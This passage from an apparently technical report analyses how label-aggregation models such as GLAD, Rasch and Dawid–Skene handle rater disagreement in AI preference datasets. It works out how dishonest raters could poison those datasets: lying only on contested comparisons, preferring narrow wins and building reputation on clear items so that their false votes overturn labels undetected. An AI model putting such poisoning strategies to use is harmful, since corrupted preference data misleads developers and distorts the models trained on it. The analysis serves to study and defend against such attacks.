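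With the percentages assumed above, a rater's second vote would match their first 50% of the time on the near tie and 60% of the time on the hidden difference. If raters had settled readings or tastes, the votes would nearly always match. Repeat judgements therefore help identify guessing, but as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, they can't show that two raters are consistently applying different criteria. A changed vote also doesn't always mean that the rater was guessing. In one case, a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

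Letting raters call a tie shows how much of their disagreement is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between any two of the remaining five, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Near ties could explain this pattern, but so could flaws that only some raters noticed.

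Developers often discard raters' tie votes. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of the individual votes in a length-filtered version of MultiPref were ties, and ignores them in training and evaluation. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes a training method with a separate state for ties, but the method infers that state from the model being trained, not from raters' tie votes.

Asking raters about features of the responses can further narrow down why they disagree. If they agree that one response is more detailed but split on which they prefer, they probably differ in taste or in how they read the criterion. If they disagree about whether a program works, a hidden difference is more likely. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked seven raters both types of question about 23 pairs. Agreement on the preferred response ranged from 40% to 100% per pair, and agreement on features from 58%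 to 100%. The researchers chose pairs that had divided AI judges, and raters stated their overall preference first, which may have influenced their later answers.

A model that reads the text can also try to predict where people will disagree. *Diverging Preferences* describes reward models that output a spread of scores instead of a single one. The best of them scored 0.65 at separating sharply contested comparisons from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Features therefore help, but not nearly enough to classify individual comparisons reliably.

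Another approach is to remove one cause of disagreement, unclear guidelines, before collecting the labels. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot on about 50 samples and then had five people label each item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items. The researchers take this as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main problem, but it is a weak test because a guideline with two plausible readings would split raters between two labels, not five.

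### How often raters disagree

Few public datasets can show why honest raters disagree, because most keep only one label per comparison. MultiPref, the most useful exception, has votes on each comparison from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used it to compare the two groups. In the smaller *DramaGrow* (2026) dataset, five people compared 96 pairs of texts from AI-written serial dramas.

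| Dataset and analysis | Raters per comparison | Handling of ties | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, *Diverging Preferences* | 4 | Leaves out comparisons with only ties or slight preferences | 39% |
| HelpSteer2, *Diverging Preferences* | 3–5 | Same, with equal scores counted as a tie | 24% |
| MultiPref, Jha | 2 experts | A tie counts as a separate label | 50.1% |
| *DramaGrow* | 5 | "Hard to distinguish" counts as a separate label | 44% |

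These figures measure different things. For instance, only 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 had raters who strongly preferred opposite responses. The *DramaGrow* figure may be lower than it would be for natural pairs, since 30 of the 96 pairs contained a deliberate change. HelpSteer2's public release leaves out comparisons with high disagreement, so *Diverging Preferences* had to restore them.

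The rule for handling ties can greatly change a result. Jha measured how often experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Each group had only two votes per comparison, so it tied whenever those votes differed, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how ties were handled. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even there, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

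In some MultiPref comparisons, both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other. These reversals don't necessarily mean that the two groups want different things, because chance could produce as many. They make up 9.2% of 2,885 comparisons, which is about 2.5% of all 10,461 in the dataset. If four people vote at random between two responses, both pairs will be unanimous and opposed one time in eight. So if a fifth of the comparisons in the dataset were near ties on which everyone voted at random, they would account for all the reversals.

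Jha's other evidence counts against near ties as the main cause of disagreement. The two groups' labels differed between 48% and 51% of the time, whether the language models being compared were close in overall quality or far apart. If near ties were the main cause, the labels should have differed more often for closely matched models. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a strong model and a weak one can still write equally good answers to an easy question.

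For *Diverging Preferences*, three of the researchers read samples of contested comparisons and looked for the causes, of which they could assign several to each comparison. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. There is no category for near ties, and the selection had already removed many of them. The researchers also had to infer the raters' motives from the responses, so if a rater had lied about two answers of very different length, the disagreement would probably have looked like a matter of taste.

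### Difficulty and disagreement are different

Raters may also agree on the wrong answer. If nearly everyone overlooks the flaw in the median program and prefers it for its neater comments, the vote will be close to unanimous and GLAD will rate the comparison as clear.

In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) found that agreement among raters is only loosely related to difficulty. Crowdworkers had marked the phrases in medical abstracts that described a trial's participants, interventions and outcomes. Yang and colleagues defined a sentence as difficult if the crowd's markings differed from those of medical experts. The correlation between this measure and agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.34 for participants, 0.30 for interventions and 0.31 for outcomes, so agreement accounts for only about a tenth of the variation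 in difficulty.

The true relationship may be stronger, because Yang and colleagues calculated these correlations from a model's predictions. Experts had marked only a small test set. On that set, difficulty scores based on the model's predictions correlated with those based on expert markings at 0.57 to 0.71. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to crowd agreement, correcting for them would raise the correlations to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

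Yang and colleagues also trained a system to find these phrases, weighting sentences by their predicted difficulty. This raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by 2.8 to 4.8 points. Weighting by predicted agreement raised it by only 0.2 to 1.7 points, so difficulty carried useful information that agreement did not. The phrases came from medical text, so the numbers would probably differ for comparisons of chatbot responses.

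### When raters disagree with themselves

Some disagreement comes from raters who have no stable view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such raters in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, sometimes scoring the same response more than once. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the content offered no basis for a real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have weighed different considerations each time.

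In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, such inconsistency did not cancel out over many raters, as random noise would tend to. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

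The new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent, because scores close to 100 have little room to vary. Removing any group of raters would also change some closely split verdicts. Still, the result matters for detecting attacks because it shows that honest raters can push contested labels in a shared direction.

### Items with more than one valid label

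The latent-truth models described so far assume that each item has one right answer. Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, replace it with a distribution of valid labels. Each time a rater looks at an item, the model draws a personal label from that distribution. The rater then reports it, possibly with a mistake. For a comparison, let q be the probability that a rater's personal label is "left", and let a be the probability that the rater reports their personal label correctly. Then

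P(vote for left) = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

An error is now a vote that differs from the rater's personal label, so voting against the majority is no longer an error in itself.

Fedorova and colleagues illustrate the difference with 210 raters who are each 80% accurate and split 110–100. If there is one true label, each of the majority's ten extra votes multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, even though 100 raters would have to be wrong when we would expect about 42. If there is a distribution of labels, the same votes give q = 54%, which means that most raters reported what they thought and were almost evenly divided.

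For a 6–4 split among equally accurate raters, the single-truth model is 94% sure that left is better. The distribution model estimates that 67% of raters personally prefer left. But this estimate depends on knowing how accurate the raters are. The split fits each of these explanations equally well:

| Accuracy a | Share with "left" as their personal label, q |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% |
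| 60% | 100% |

The last row is the single-truth explanation with less accurate raters. Only the raters' votes on other comparisons can help decide between the rows. When q is 50%, the formula gives 50% for every value of a, so a vote on an evenly divided comparison provides no evidence about the rater's accuracy.

Fedorova and colleagues built this assumption into the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD and tested both on seven datasets. The assumption did not consistently make the most likely labels more accurate. For GLAD, accuracy rose on three datasets, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The probabilities improved more clearly. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell on six datasets for the Dawid–Skene model and on five for GLAD. On the Duchenne smiles, GLAD's log loss fell from 2.07 to 0.75.

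Estimating the distribution of preferences on a comparison requires many raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of raters who preferred each response as a training target, but MultiPref has only four votes per comparison. Even if ten raters split 6–4 in favor of the left response, a 95% confidence interval for the share of raters who would prefer it runs from 31% to 83%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset that is better suited to estimating this share, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts.

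Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, go further and treat each rater as having their own stable correct answer. They used a dataset in which four people judged how 500 pairs of sentences were logically related and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues could therefore define an error either as a label that differs from the consensus or as one that the same rater later rejects.

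| | Error means departing from the consensus | Error means later rejecting one's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between items (standard deviation, log-odds) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Variation between raters (standard deviation, log-odds) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |

Under the first definition, errors depend mainly on the item, as in a model with item difficulty. Under the second, they depend almost entirely on the rater, and people were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items. Four raters are also too few to measure variation between people precisely. The second definition suits honest raters with unusual views, but it relies on raters' later judgments of their own labels, so a dishonest rater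 could pass by approving the same false label twice.

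## Whether difficulty excuses a rater's errors

A concentrated attack escapes only if lies about contested comparisons barely lower the attacker's estimated ability. A short calculation shows that this holds for GLAD but not for the Rasch model, although both include difficulty. Only GLAD lowers a rater's estimated ability less for failing a hard question than for failing an easy one.

### The cost of one error

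All these models estimate a rater's ability as the value that makes the rater's answers most probable. At that value, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the answers) has a slope of zero. Let P be the chance of a correct answer and P′ the rate at which P rises with ability. A correct answer adds P′/P to the slope, and a wrong answer subtracts P′/(1 − P). If one answer changes from right to wrong, the slope therefore falls by

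P′/P + P′/(1 − P) = P′/(P(1 − P))

The more an error lowers the slope, the further the ability estimate must drop before the slope returns to zero. This assumes, for now, that the correct answers and the item parameters are fixed.

In GLAD, P = σ(αβ), so P′ = βP(1 − P) and an error has weight β. In the Rasch model, P′ = P(1 − P) and the weight is 1. The two-parameter model multiplies P′ by the discrimination a, so the weight is a. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, give estimating equations for exams in which each answer has weight 1 under the Rasch model and a under the two-parameter model.

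The three-parameter model takes one more step. Write σ for σ(a(θ − b)), the chance of a correct answer without the guessing floor g. Then P′ = a(1 − g)σ(1 − σ) and 1 − P = (1 − g)(1 − σ), and most of the terms cancel:

| Model | Cost of an error | Where errors are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | β | Unclear items |
| Rasch | 1 | Nowhere |
| Two-parameter | a | Items with low discrimination |
| Three-parameter | aσ/P | Items with low discrimination, and hard items |
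| Boltzmann-rational | Reward gap | Near ties |

The Dawid–Skene model with a single reliability p per rater treats errors as the Rasch model does. If ability means the log-odds of p, an error lowers the rater's score by 1 compared with a correct answer, on every item.

Each model measures ability on its own scale, so penalties for errors are comparable only within one model. In GLAD, the penalty for an error on an item of clarity 0.1 is one-twentieth of the penalty on an item of clarity 2. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same ratio for reward gaps of 0.1 and 2. The formula that Shejole and colleagues use to update a rater's competence also gives this ratio. Reversing a choice changes the sign of that comparison's reward gap in the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so competence falls in proportion to the gap. Crowd-BT, which assumes that raters sometimes follow the reversed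 ranking, gives similar results, with penalties of 0.2 and 3.9 for the two gaps when η = 0.8.

### Why the Rasch model does not excuse errors on hard items

Because every answer has the same weight in the Rasch model, the estimated ability θ solves a simple equation:

number of correct answers = sum of σ(θ − b) over the items answered

If all raters answer the same items, the right-hand side is the same function of θ for everyone. Two raters with the same number of correct answers then get the same ability estimate, even if one missed the ten hardest items and the other missed the ten easiest.

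In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers, or raw score, is a sufficient statistic for ability. Linacre (1992) explains in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* that an examiner who knows the raw score learns nothing more about ability from the individual answers. This holds only if the answers follow the model, and Linacre adds that real answers never do so exactly. An attacker's answers certainly don't follow it. Their errors all fall on contested items, which may reveal a lot about the attacker, but the Rasch estimate of ability doesn't use that pattern.

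In the Rasch model, item difficulty affects ability estimates when raters answer different items. A rater with 80 correct answers out of 100 hard items gets a higher estimate than one with 80 out of 100 easy items. This allowance depends on which items a rater received, so it is the same for an honest rater and an attacker who received the same items.

In the two-parameter model, some errors lower a person's estimated ability more than others because the questions differ in discrimination, not difficulty. Shim, Bonifay and Wiedermann (2022), in *Parsimonious asymmetric item response theory modeling with the complementary log-log link*, give an example with three questions of increasing difficulty and discriminations of 0.5, 0.8 and 2. A person who answers only the hardest one correctly gets an ability of 0.36, while a person who answers only the two easier ones correctly gets −0.02. The Rasch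 model reverses the order, giving −0.31 for one correct answer and 0.31 for two.

The choice between the two-parameter model and GLAD matters for comparisons with a hidden difference, such as a program with a subtle bug. Most raters may miss the bug while the most able ones find it. The two-parameter model can describe this comparison as both difficult and highly discriminating, in which case a wrong answer lowers a rater's estimated ability a lot. GLAD has only one item parameter, so if the split vote leads to a low clarity estimate for the comparison, errors on it have little effect on estimated ability.

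### How a guessing floor makes hard errors cheap again

A guessing floor gives the three-parameter model some of GLAD's leniency toward errors on hard items. If a rater still has a 50% chance of being right when an item is far above their ability, a correct answer to a very hard item is weak evidence of ability, so a wrong answer lowers the rater's estimated ability only a little. The table uses the same rater of ability 2 and the same four items as the earlier comparison of the models.

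| Cost of an error | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rasch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-parameter, floor of 20% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Three-parameter, floor of 50% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

With a floor of 50%, an error on the very hard item counts against the rater about a fifth as much as one on the easy item. For a weaker rater of ability 0.5, it counts for only 0.06. The raw score therefore no longer determines ability. De Ayala (2022) notes in *The Three-Parameter Model* that this model has no sufficient statistics for its parameters.

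Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, show the effect with a made-up test of ten questions. One imaginary pupil answers the five easier questions correctly and fails the rest. The pupil's estimated ability is 0.06 under the two-parameter model and −0.22 under the three-parameter model with a floor of 20%. Five other pupils each fail one more question.

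| Difficulty of the extra question failed | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, two-parameter | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Ability, three-parameter | −1.00 | −1.24 | −1.44 | −1.57 | −1.64 |

These five questions have the same discrimination, so under the two-parameter model an extra failure lowers the estimate by the same amount whichever question it is on. Under the three-parameter model, failing the easiest lowers it by 1.42, nearly twice as much as failing the hardest.

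Jian and colleagues also tested a fourth parameter, which caps the chance of a correct answer below 100% to allow for careless slips. With a cap of 95% and the same floor, failing the easiest question lowers the estimate only from −0.13 to −0.19. Such a cap would help honest raters who occasionally click the wrong button on a clear comparison, but not an attacker who never makes such errors.

Even without a guessing parameter, the shape of the curve can reduce the penalty for errors on hard items. Shim and colleagues study the model P = 1 − exp(−exp(θ − b)), whose only item parameter is difficulty. Applying the same calculation to this curve gives a penalty of exp(θ − b)/P, which is close to 1 on very hard items and 2.9 on an item one unit below the rater's ability. In their five-question test, a person who answers only the easiest question correctly scores −1.47, while a person who answers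 only the next easiest correctly scores −2.13.

Models with item difficulty therefore differ in how much they excuse errors on hard items. GLAD excuses them strongly, the three-parameter model excuses them to an extent that depends on its floor, and the Rasch model does not excuse them at all. A developer has to check the model's formula to know how exposed a system is to a concentrated attack.

### When the model is unsure of the right answer

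So far, the model has known which answers were right. Latent-truth models have only a probability q that the favoured answer is correct. As in GLAD's M-step, Wullschleger and colleagues score each vote by its expected log-likelihood, which averages over both possible answers. A vote for the favoured answer counts as correct with weight q and as wrong with weight 1 − q. A vote for the other answer has these weights the other way round. Switching from the favoured answer to the other one therefore costs

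(2q − 1) × the full cost of an error

The factor is 0.90 at q = 0.95 but only 0.10 at q = 0.55. When the two answers are equally probable, the penalty is zero, whatever the item's difficulty.

This discount applies to every model in the table and also to the Dawid–Skene model, where it is the partial credit for votes on answers that are still uncertain. At q = 0.55, a lie under Dawid–Skene loses only a tenth of a point. Zhou and colleagues, whose model adds item tables to Dawid–Skene, weight each vote by the same label probabilities when fitting it. So part of an attacker's protection comes from uncertainty about the answer and doesn't require a difficulty parameter.

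In GLAD, the two discounts compound, because low clarity also lowers the model's confidence in the answer. Suppose four raters of ability 2 split 3–1. At clarity 2, the favoured answer is almost certain and the penalty for an error is 2.0. At clarity 0.1, the same votes give q = 0.60, so the penalty is 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.02. The ratio is about 1 to 100, compared with 1 to 20 from clarity alone.

The calculation holds q fixed, but a rater's own vote also affects q, and a rater with a good record supplies much of the evidence for their own answer. Suppose the other votes on an item give left a 55% chance, and the last rater has an estimated reliability of 90%. If this rater votes left, the probability of left rises to 92% and they earn 0.92 points. If they vote right, the probability of right becomes 88% and they earn 0.88. Lying by voting right therefore loses the rater 0.04 points instead of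 0.10.

That effect is strongest when few others have voted on the item or their votes nearly cancel out. With a large majority on the other side, one vote hardly changes q.

### Which items reveal the most about ability

An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs items that reveal little about ability. The standard measure of what an item reveals is its Fisher information, which is the square of the cost of an error times P(1 − P). In GLAD this is

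β²P(1 − P), with P = σ(αβ)

For a given ability, information is low at both extremes. On a very clear item, nearly every competent rater is right, so the answer rarely distinguishes them. On a very unclear one, even an excellent rater is almost guessing. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

αβ × (2P − 1) = 2

The solution is αβ ≈ 2.4, where P is about 92%. The most revealing items have a clarity of 2.4 for a rater of ability 1 and 1.2 for a rater of ability 2.

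In the Rasch model, the information is P(1 − P), where P is the rater's chance of being right. Chang and Ying point out that it peaks when difficulty equals ability, where the rater is right half the time. The table compares the two models on items where a rater has the same chance of being right.

| αβ in GLAD | Chance of a correct answer | Information in GLAD, share of its peak | Information in Rasch, share of its peak |
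|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | under 1% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% | 79% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% | 31% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% | 7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% | 1% |

The models differ most on items that a rater is about as likely to get wrong as right. In Rasch, these items give the most information about a rater's ability, because a more able rater would do clearly better on them. In GLAD, they give almost none, because no one can do much better than chance.

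An attacker facing GLAD is therefore safest on items where honest raters are right only about half the time, and more exposed on moderately hard items, where they are right perhaps 80% or 90% of the time. This comparison uses the average evidence from answers that follow the model. A deliberate lie on an even clearer item would be stronger evidence against the attacker, but an attacker who concentrates on items where honest raters disagree avoids those.

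When a contested item has few votes, its estimated clarity need not be close to zero. Under GLAD's priors, a 2–2 split among four raters of ability 1 gave an estimated clarity of 1.0, which is 45% of the peak. The attacker instead benefits from the other discount, because the split leaves the two answers equally probable and so neither vote counts against anyone.

### An example with 100 comparisons

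Suppose raters label the same 100 comparisons, 90 clear and 10 contested. A typical honest rater is right 98% of the time on the clear ones and 55% of the time on the contested ones. GLAD can represent this with an ability of 2 and clarities of 2 and 0.1, and Rasch can with an ability of 2 and difficulties of −2 and 1.8. Assume for now that the correct answers and these item parameters are fixed.

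For example, three raters might each judge 90 clear comparisons and 10 contested ones. The careful honest rater gets all the clear ones and five of the contested ones right. The careless honest rater also gets five contested ones right but makes mistakes on two clear ones. The attacker gets all the clear ones right and all the contested ones wrong.

| | Careful honest rater | Careless honest rater | Attacker |
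|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Dawid–Skene reliability | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Rasch ability | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GLAD ability | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on the 100 comparisons implied by Rasch | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 100 comparisons implied by GLAD | 96% | 93% | 95% |

Dawid–Skene and Rasch rank the attacker last, but GLAD ranks the attacker above the careless honest rater, even though the attacker made more errors. The honest rater's two slips on clear comparisons add 2 × 2 = 4 to the penalty, while the attacker's five extra errors on contested comparisons add only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With the prior on ability that Whitehill and colleagues chose, the ability estimates are 2.4, 1.8 and 2.3, in the same order. A developer who used GLAD to remove the lowest-rated person would therefore remove an honest rater.

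GLAD estimates an ability of 3.8 for the careful rater and 2.9 for the attacker, but the attacker's answers provide almost no evidence for this gap. Both abilities imply near-perfect accuracy on clear comparisons and little better than chance on contested ones, so the attacker's answers are only 1.3 times as probable at an ability of 2.9 as at 3.8. The corresponding ratio is 8 for Dawid–Skene, between reliabilities of 90% and 95%, and 19 for Rasch, between abilities of 1.2 and 2.3.

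If the ten contested comparisons are only moderately hard, with a clarity of 1 instead of 0.1, the typical honest rater gets 88% of them right. If the careful rater gets nine right, in line with that rate, GLAD estimates that rater's ability at 2.9 and the attacker's at 1.5. The attacker's answers are more than 6,000 times as probable at an ability of 1.5 as at 2.9, so the lies are easy to detect, although the same number went undetected when honest raters were nearly guessing.

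In the original example, the attacker is hard to catch even without GLAD. The five-point gap in Dawid–Skene reliability is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the gap would be more than four standard errors. But however certain the estimate was, a developer who removes only raters below a fixed threshold would keep someone with a reliability of 90%, which is higher than most raters scored in MultiPref.

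The attacker benefits further when the model is uncertain about the answers. Suppose the Dawid–Skene model gives the correct answer a probability of only 55% on each of the ten contested comparisons. The careful rater then earns 5.0 points on them and the attacker 4.5. Their reliabilities become 95.0% and 94.5%, so the careless rater, at 93.0%, now ranks last under Dawid–Skene too.

### When the model also estimates difficulty

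In practice, the model has to estimate the item parameters from the same votes, including the attacker's. A lie can therefore make an item look harder, which reduces the penalty for that lie. The size of this effect depends mainly on how many people labelled the item.

Suppose GLAD uses the priors of Whitehill and colleagues, with every rater's ability fixed at 1. An item's votes would split 80–20 if everyone were honest, but one rater who would have voted with the majority lies.

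| | Five raters | Fifty raters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes without the lie | 4–1 | 40–10 |
| Votes with the lie | 3–2 | 39–11 |
| Estimated clarity | Falls from 1.7 to 1.0 | Falls from 1.4 to 1.3 |
| Probability of the leading answer | Falls from 99% to 74% | Stays near 100% |
| Cost of the lie, β × (2q − 1) | Falls from 1.7 to 0.5 | Falls from 1.4 to 1.3 |

Re-estimating the item removes about 70% of the penalty for the lie with five raters, but about 8% with fifty. One vote is a fifth of the evidence about an item with five labels, while a rater's ability may be estimated from hundreds of votes. Lowering the clarity of one item therefore worsens the fit elsewhere much less than lowering the ability of a rater who was right on all the others. This supports the first premise of the argument for escape in datasets with few labels per item, but much less in datasets with many.

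Some indirect evidence comes from CIFAR10N, the only dataset on which Wullschleger and colleagues recovered rater abilities poorly. It has three labels per image, while CIFAR10H, a similar dataset, has about 51. Raters in both datasets supplied about 200 labels each on average, so having many labels per rater evidently did not make up for having few per image. The datasets may differ in other ways, though, and the researchers did not test dishonest raters on them.

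An attacker's good record on clear items can also help make contested items look unclear. When GLAD updates an item's clarity, it weights each vote by the rater's ability, so a wrong vote from a highly rated person lowers the clarity more than one from a poor rater. Something similar happens in the two-parameter model, where an item has low discrimination if strong raters do no better on it than weak ones. If several attackers with excellent records fail an item, its estimated discrimination falls, and their errors on it count less against them.

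Re-estimation has a smaller effect in the Rasch model. If five raters of equal ability split 4–1 for the right answer, the fitted difficulty gives each an 80% chance of being right. A lie that makes the split 3–2 lowers this to 60%. The lie lowers the attacker's score by one point, but it also lowers their expected score on that item by 0.2, which offsets a fifth of the loss. With fifty raters, it offsets a fiftieth. Everyone who labelled the item gets the same allowance. If all raters answered the same items, their ranking still follows their raw scores, so the attacker gains no advantage over the others.

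The usual fitting procedure makes this worse by ignoring the uncertainty in the item parameters. GLAD estimates an item's clarity from perhaps four votes, then updates abilities as if that estimate were exact. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* discusses the same shortcut in exams. An ability estimator that is unbiased when the item parameters are exact can become biased when they are estimated. Wullschleger and colleagues partly avoid the shortcut by fitting a distribution for each ability and item parameter, but they use single values when they infer the labels.

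A developer can also limit how much difficulty can vary. Zhou and colleagues penalise large values in their tables of rater and item error tendencies, because a few labels per item fluctuate too much to fit exactly. They suggest setting the item penalty to the rater penalty times the ratio of labels per rater to labels per item. With 200 labels per rater and four per item, the item penalty would be 50 times as large. If there are two possible labels, even the weakest penalty they tried would then keep every entry in an item's table between −0.08 and 0.08. Item difficulty could then lower a 90% chance of a correct answer no further than 88%.

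The penalty leaves so little room for difficulty that the model is close to Dawid–Skene, and an attacker can't excuse many errors by making items look hard. But honest errors on hard items also count against a rater, so someone who happens to receive many contested comparisons will look less reliable than an equally good rater who receives clear ones. The penalty also leaves the 2q − 1 discount in place, so votes on items with no clear winner still provide little evidence of who is lying.

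## How few votes overturn a contested item, and what experiments found

A low penalty for lying does little for attackers unless their lies also change the accepted labels. The fourth premise of the argument for escape is that a few dishonest votes can do this on a contested comparison, and GLAD's formula shows how few are needed.

### Counting the votes

If left and right are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, GLAD favours the response whose supporters have the greater total ability. Suppose ten honest raters of ability 1 split 6–4 for the left response. If two attackers of ability 1.5 then vote right, the right side has 4 + 3 = 7 and the left side 6, so the accepted label changes. With a 9–1 split, changing the label takes six such attackers, because five would bring the right side to only 8.5 against the left side's 9.

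Attackers can plausibly have abilities 1.5 times those of honest raters. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, GLAD estimated the attacker's ability at 2.9 and the careless honest rater's at 1.9. The table shows how many attackers it takes to overturn each split among ten honest raters, not counting ties.

| Honest split | Majority voting | GLAD, attackers of ability 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 1 | 1 |
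| 6–4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8–2 | 7 | 5 |
| 9–1 | 9 | 6 |
| 10–0 | 11 | 7 |

This table omits clarity because clarity affects only GLAD's confidence in the winning response. After the two attackers overturn the 6–4 split, GLAD gives the wrong response a probability of 73% if β = 1 and 52% if β = 0.1, but a developer who keeps only the winning label loses this difference.

This result depends on equal priors. If one label is more common, the model adds that label's prior log-odds to the vote. These do not shrink with β, so the prior determines the inferred label on a very unclear item. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this by treating all labels as equally likely when they infer the answers. That is reasonable for comparisons, provided the developer shows the two responses in random order.

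Under the Rasch model, item difficulty can help attackers. If raters of ability 1 are right 60% of the time on an item, its difficulty is 0.59, so each of their votes has weight 0.41, while the vote of a rater with ability 1.5 has weight 0.91. An honest margin of two votes is then worth 0.81, and a single attacker with an estimated ability of 1.5 can overturn it. Lying on hard items lowers an attacker's ability estimate more under the Rasch model than under GLAD, but an attacker whose estimate stays high has more power on those items.

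### Narrow and large overturns

So far, the abilities and the clarity have stayed fixed. When GLAD re-estimates the clarity after the attack, the outcome depends on how decisively the attackers won. The next table shows the effect of adding different numbers of attackers of ability 1.5 to the 6–4 split, using the priors of Whitehill and colleagues and still keeping all abilities fixed. The last column is the penalty for having voted for the losing response, β × (2q − 1).

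| Attackers added | Estimated clarity | Probability of the honest majority's choice | Cost of voting for the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 34% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | under 1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | under 1% | 1.1 |

Two attackers win narrowly, which makes the item look less clear than before, so the six honest raters who voted correctly and lost are penalized very little. Ten attackers win by a wide margin, which makes the item look clearer than before the attack, and the same six raters are penalized five times as much.

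If this happens on many items, the honest raters' estimated abilities fall and the attackers' rise, which changes the weights on every other item. The Dawid–Skene model has the same feedback because it also scores raters against answers that the attackers helped to choose. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should prefer narrow wins, while a large group can try to control the estimates.

### With only four votes

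These examples add attackers to a full set of honest votes, but preference datasets usually collect a fixed number of votes, so each attacker replaces an honest rater. With four votes per comparison, as in MultiPref, and ties settled by a coin toss, the response that most honest raters favour wins with the following probabilities.

| Share of honest raters who favour it | No attacker | One attacker, equal weight | One attacker with 1.5 times the weight |
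|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 43% | 22% |
| 75% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| 95% | 99% | 93% | 86% |

An attacker who casts one vote in four is enough to make the less popular response the likelier winner of a 60–40 comparison. But the accepted label was already unreliable, since the first column shows that the less popular response would win 35% of the time with only honest raters.

If one rater in ten is an attacker and the developer assigns raters at random, about two thirds of comparisons have no attacker among their four raters. Across all 60–40 comparisons, the popular response's average chance of winning falls from 65% to 56%, or to 49% if the attackers' votes carry the extra weight. Premise 4 therefore holds for individual contested comparisons, but changing most of them takes either many attackers or some control over which comparisons they label.

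### Attacks on the Dawid–Skene model

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, tested this kind of strategy against the Dawid–Skene model, using real labels. They computed the attackers' labels by maximising

number of changed labels + λ × (sum of the attackers' estimated accuracies)

with λ = 1. Each attacker has two accuracies, one per true label, so a perfect reputation is worth only as much as two changed labels. The attackers mostly build a reputation because it gives their votes weight. They agree with the honest raters on items that they are unlikely to overturn and save their opposition for items that they can.

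The attackers knew the model and saw every honest label, but they could not choose which items to label. Each got a random set of items, as large as the average honest rater's. Miao and colleagues raised the percentage of attackers from 3% to 27% and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table shows the results at 27%.

| Dataset | Items | Honest labels per item | Accepted labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
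| Duchenne smiles | 2,134 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Product pairs | 8,315 | 3 | 30% or less |
| Tweets about companies | 1,000 | 20 | about 2% or less |

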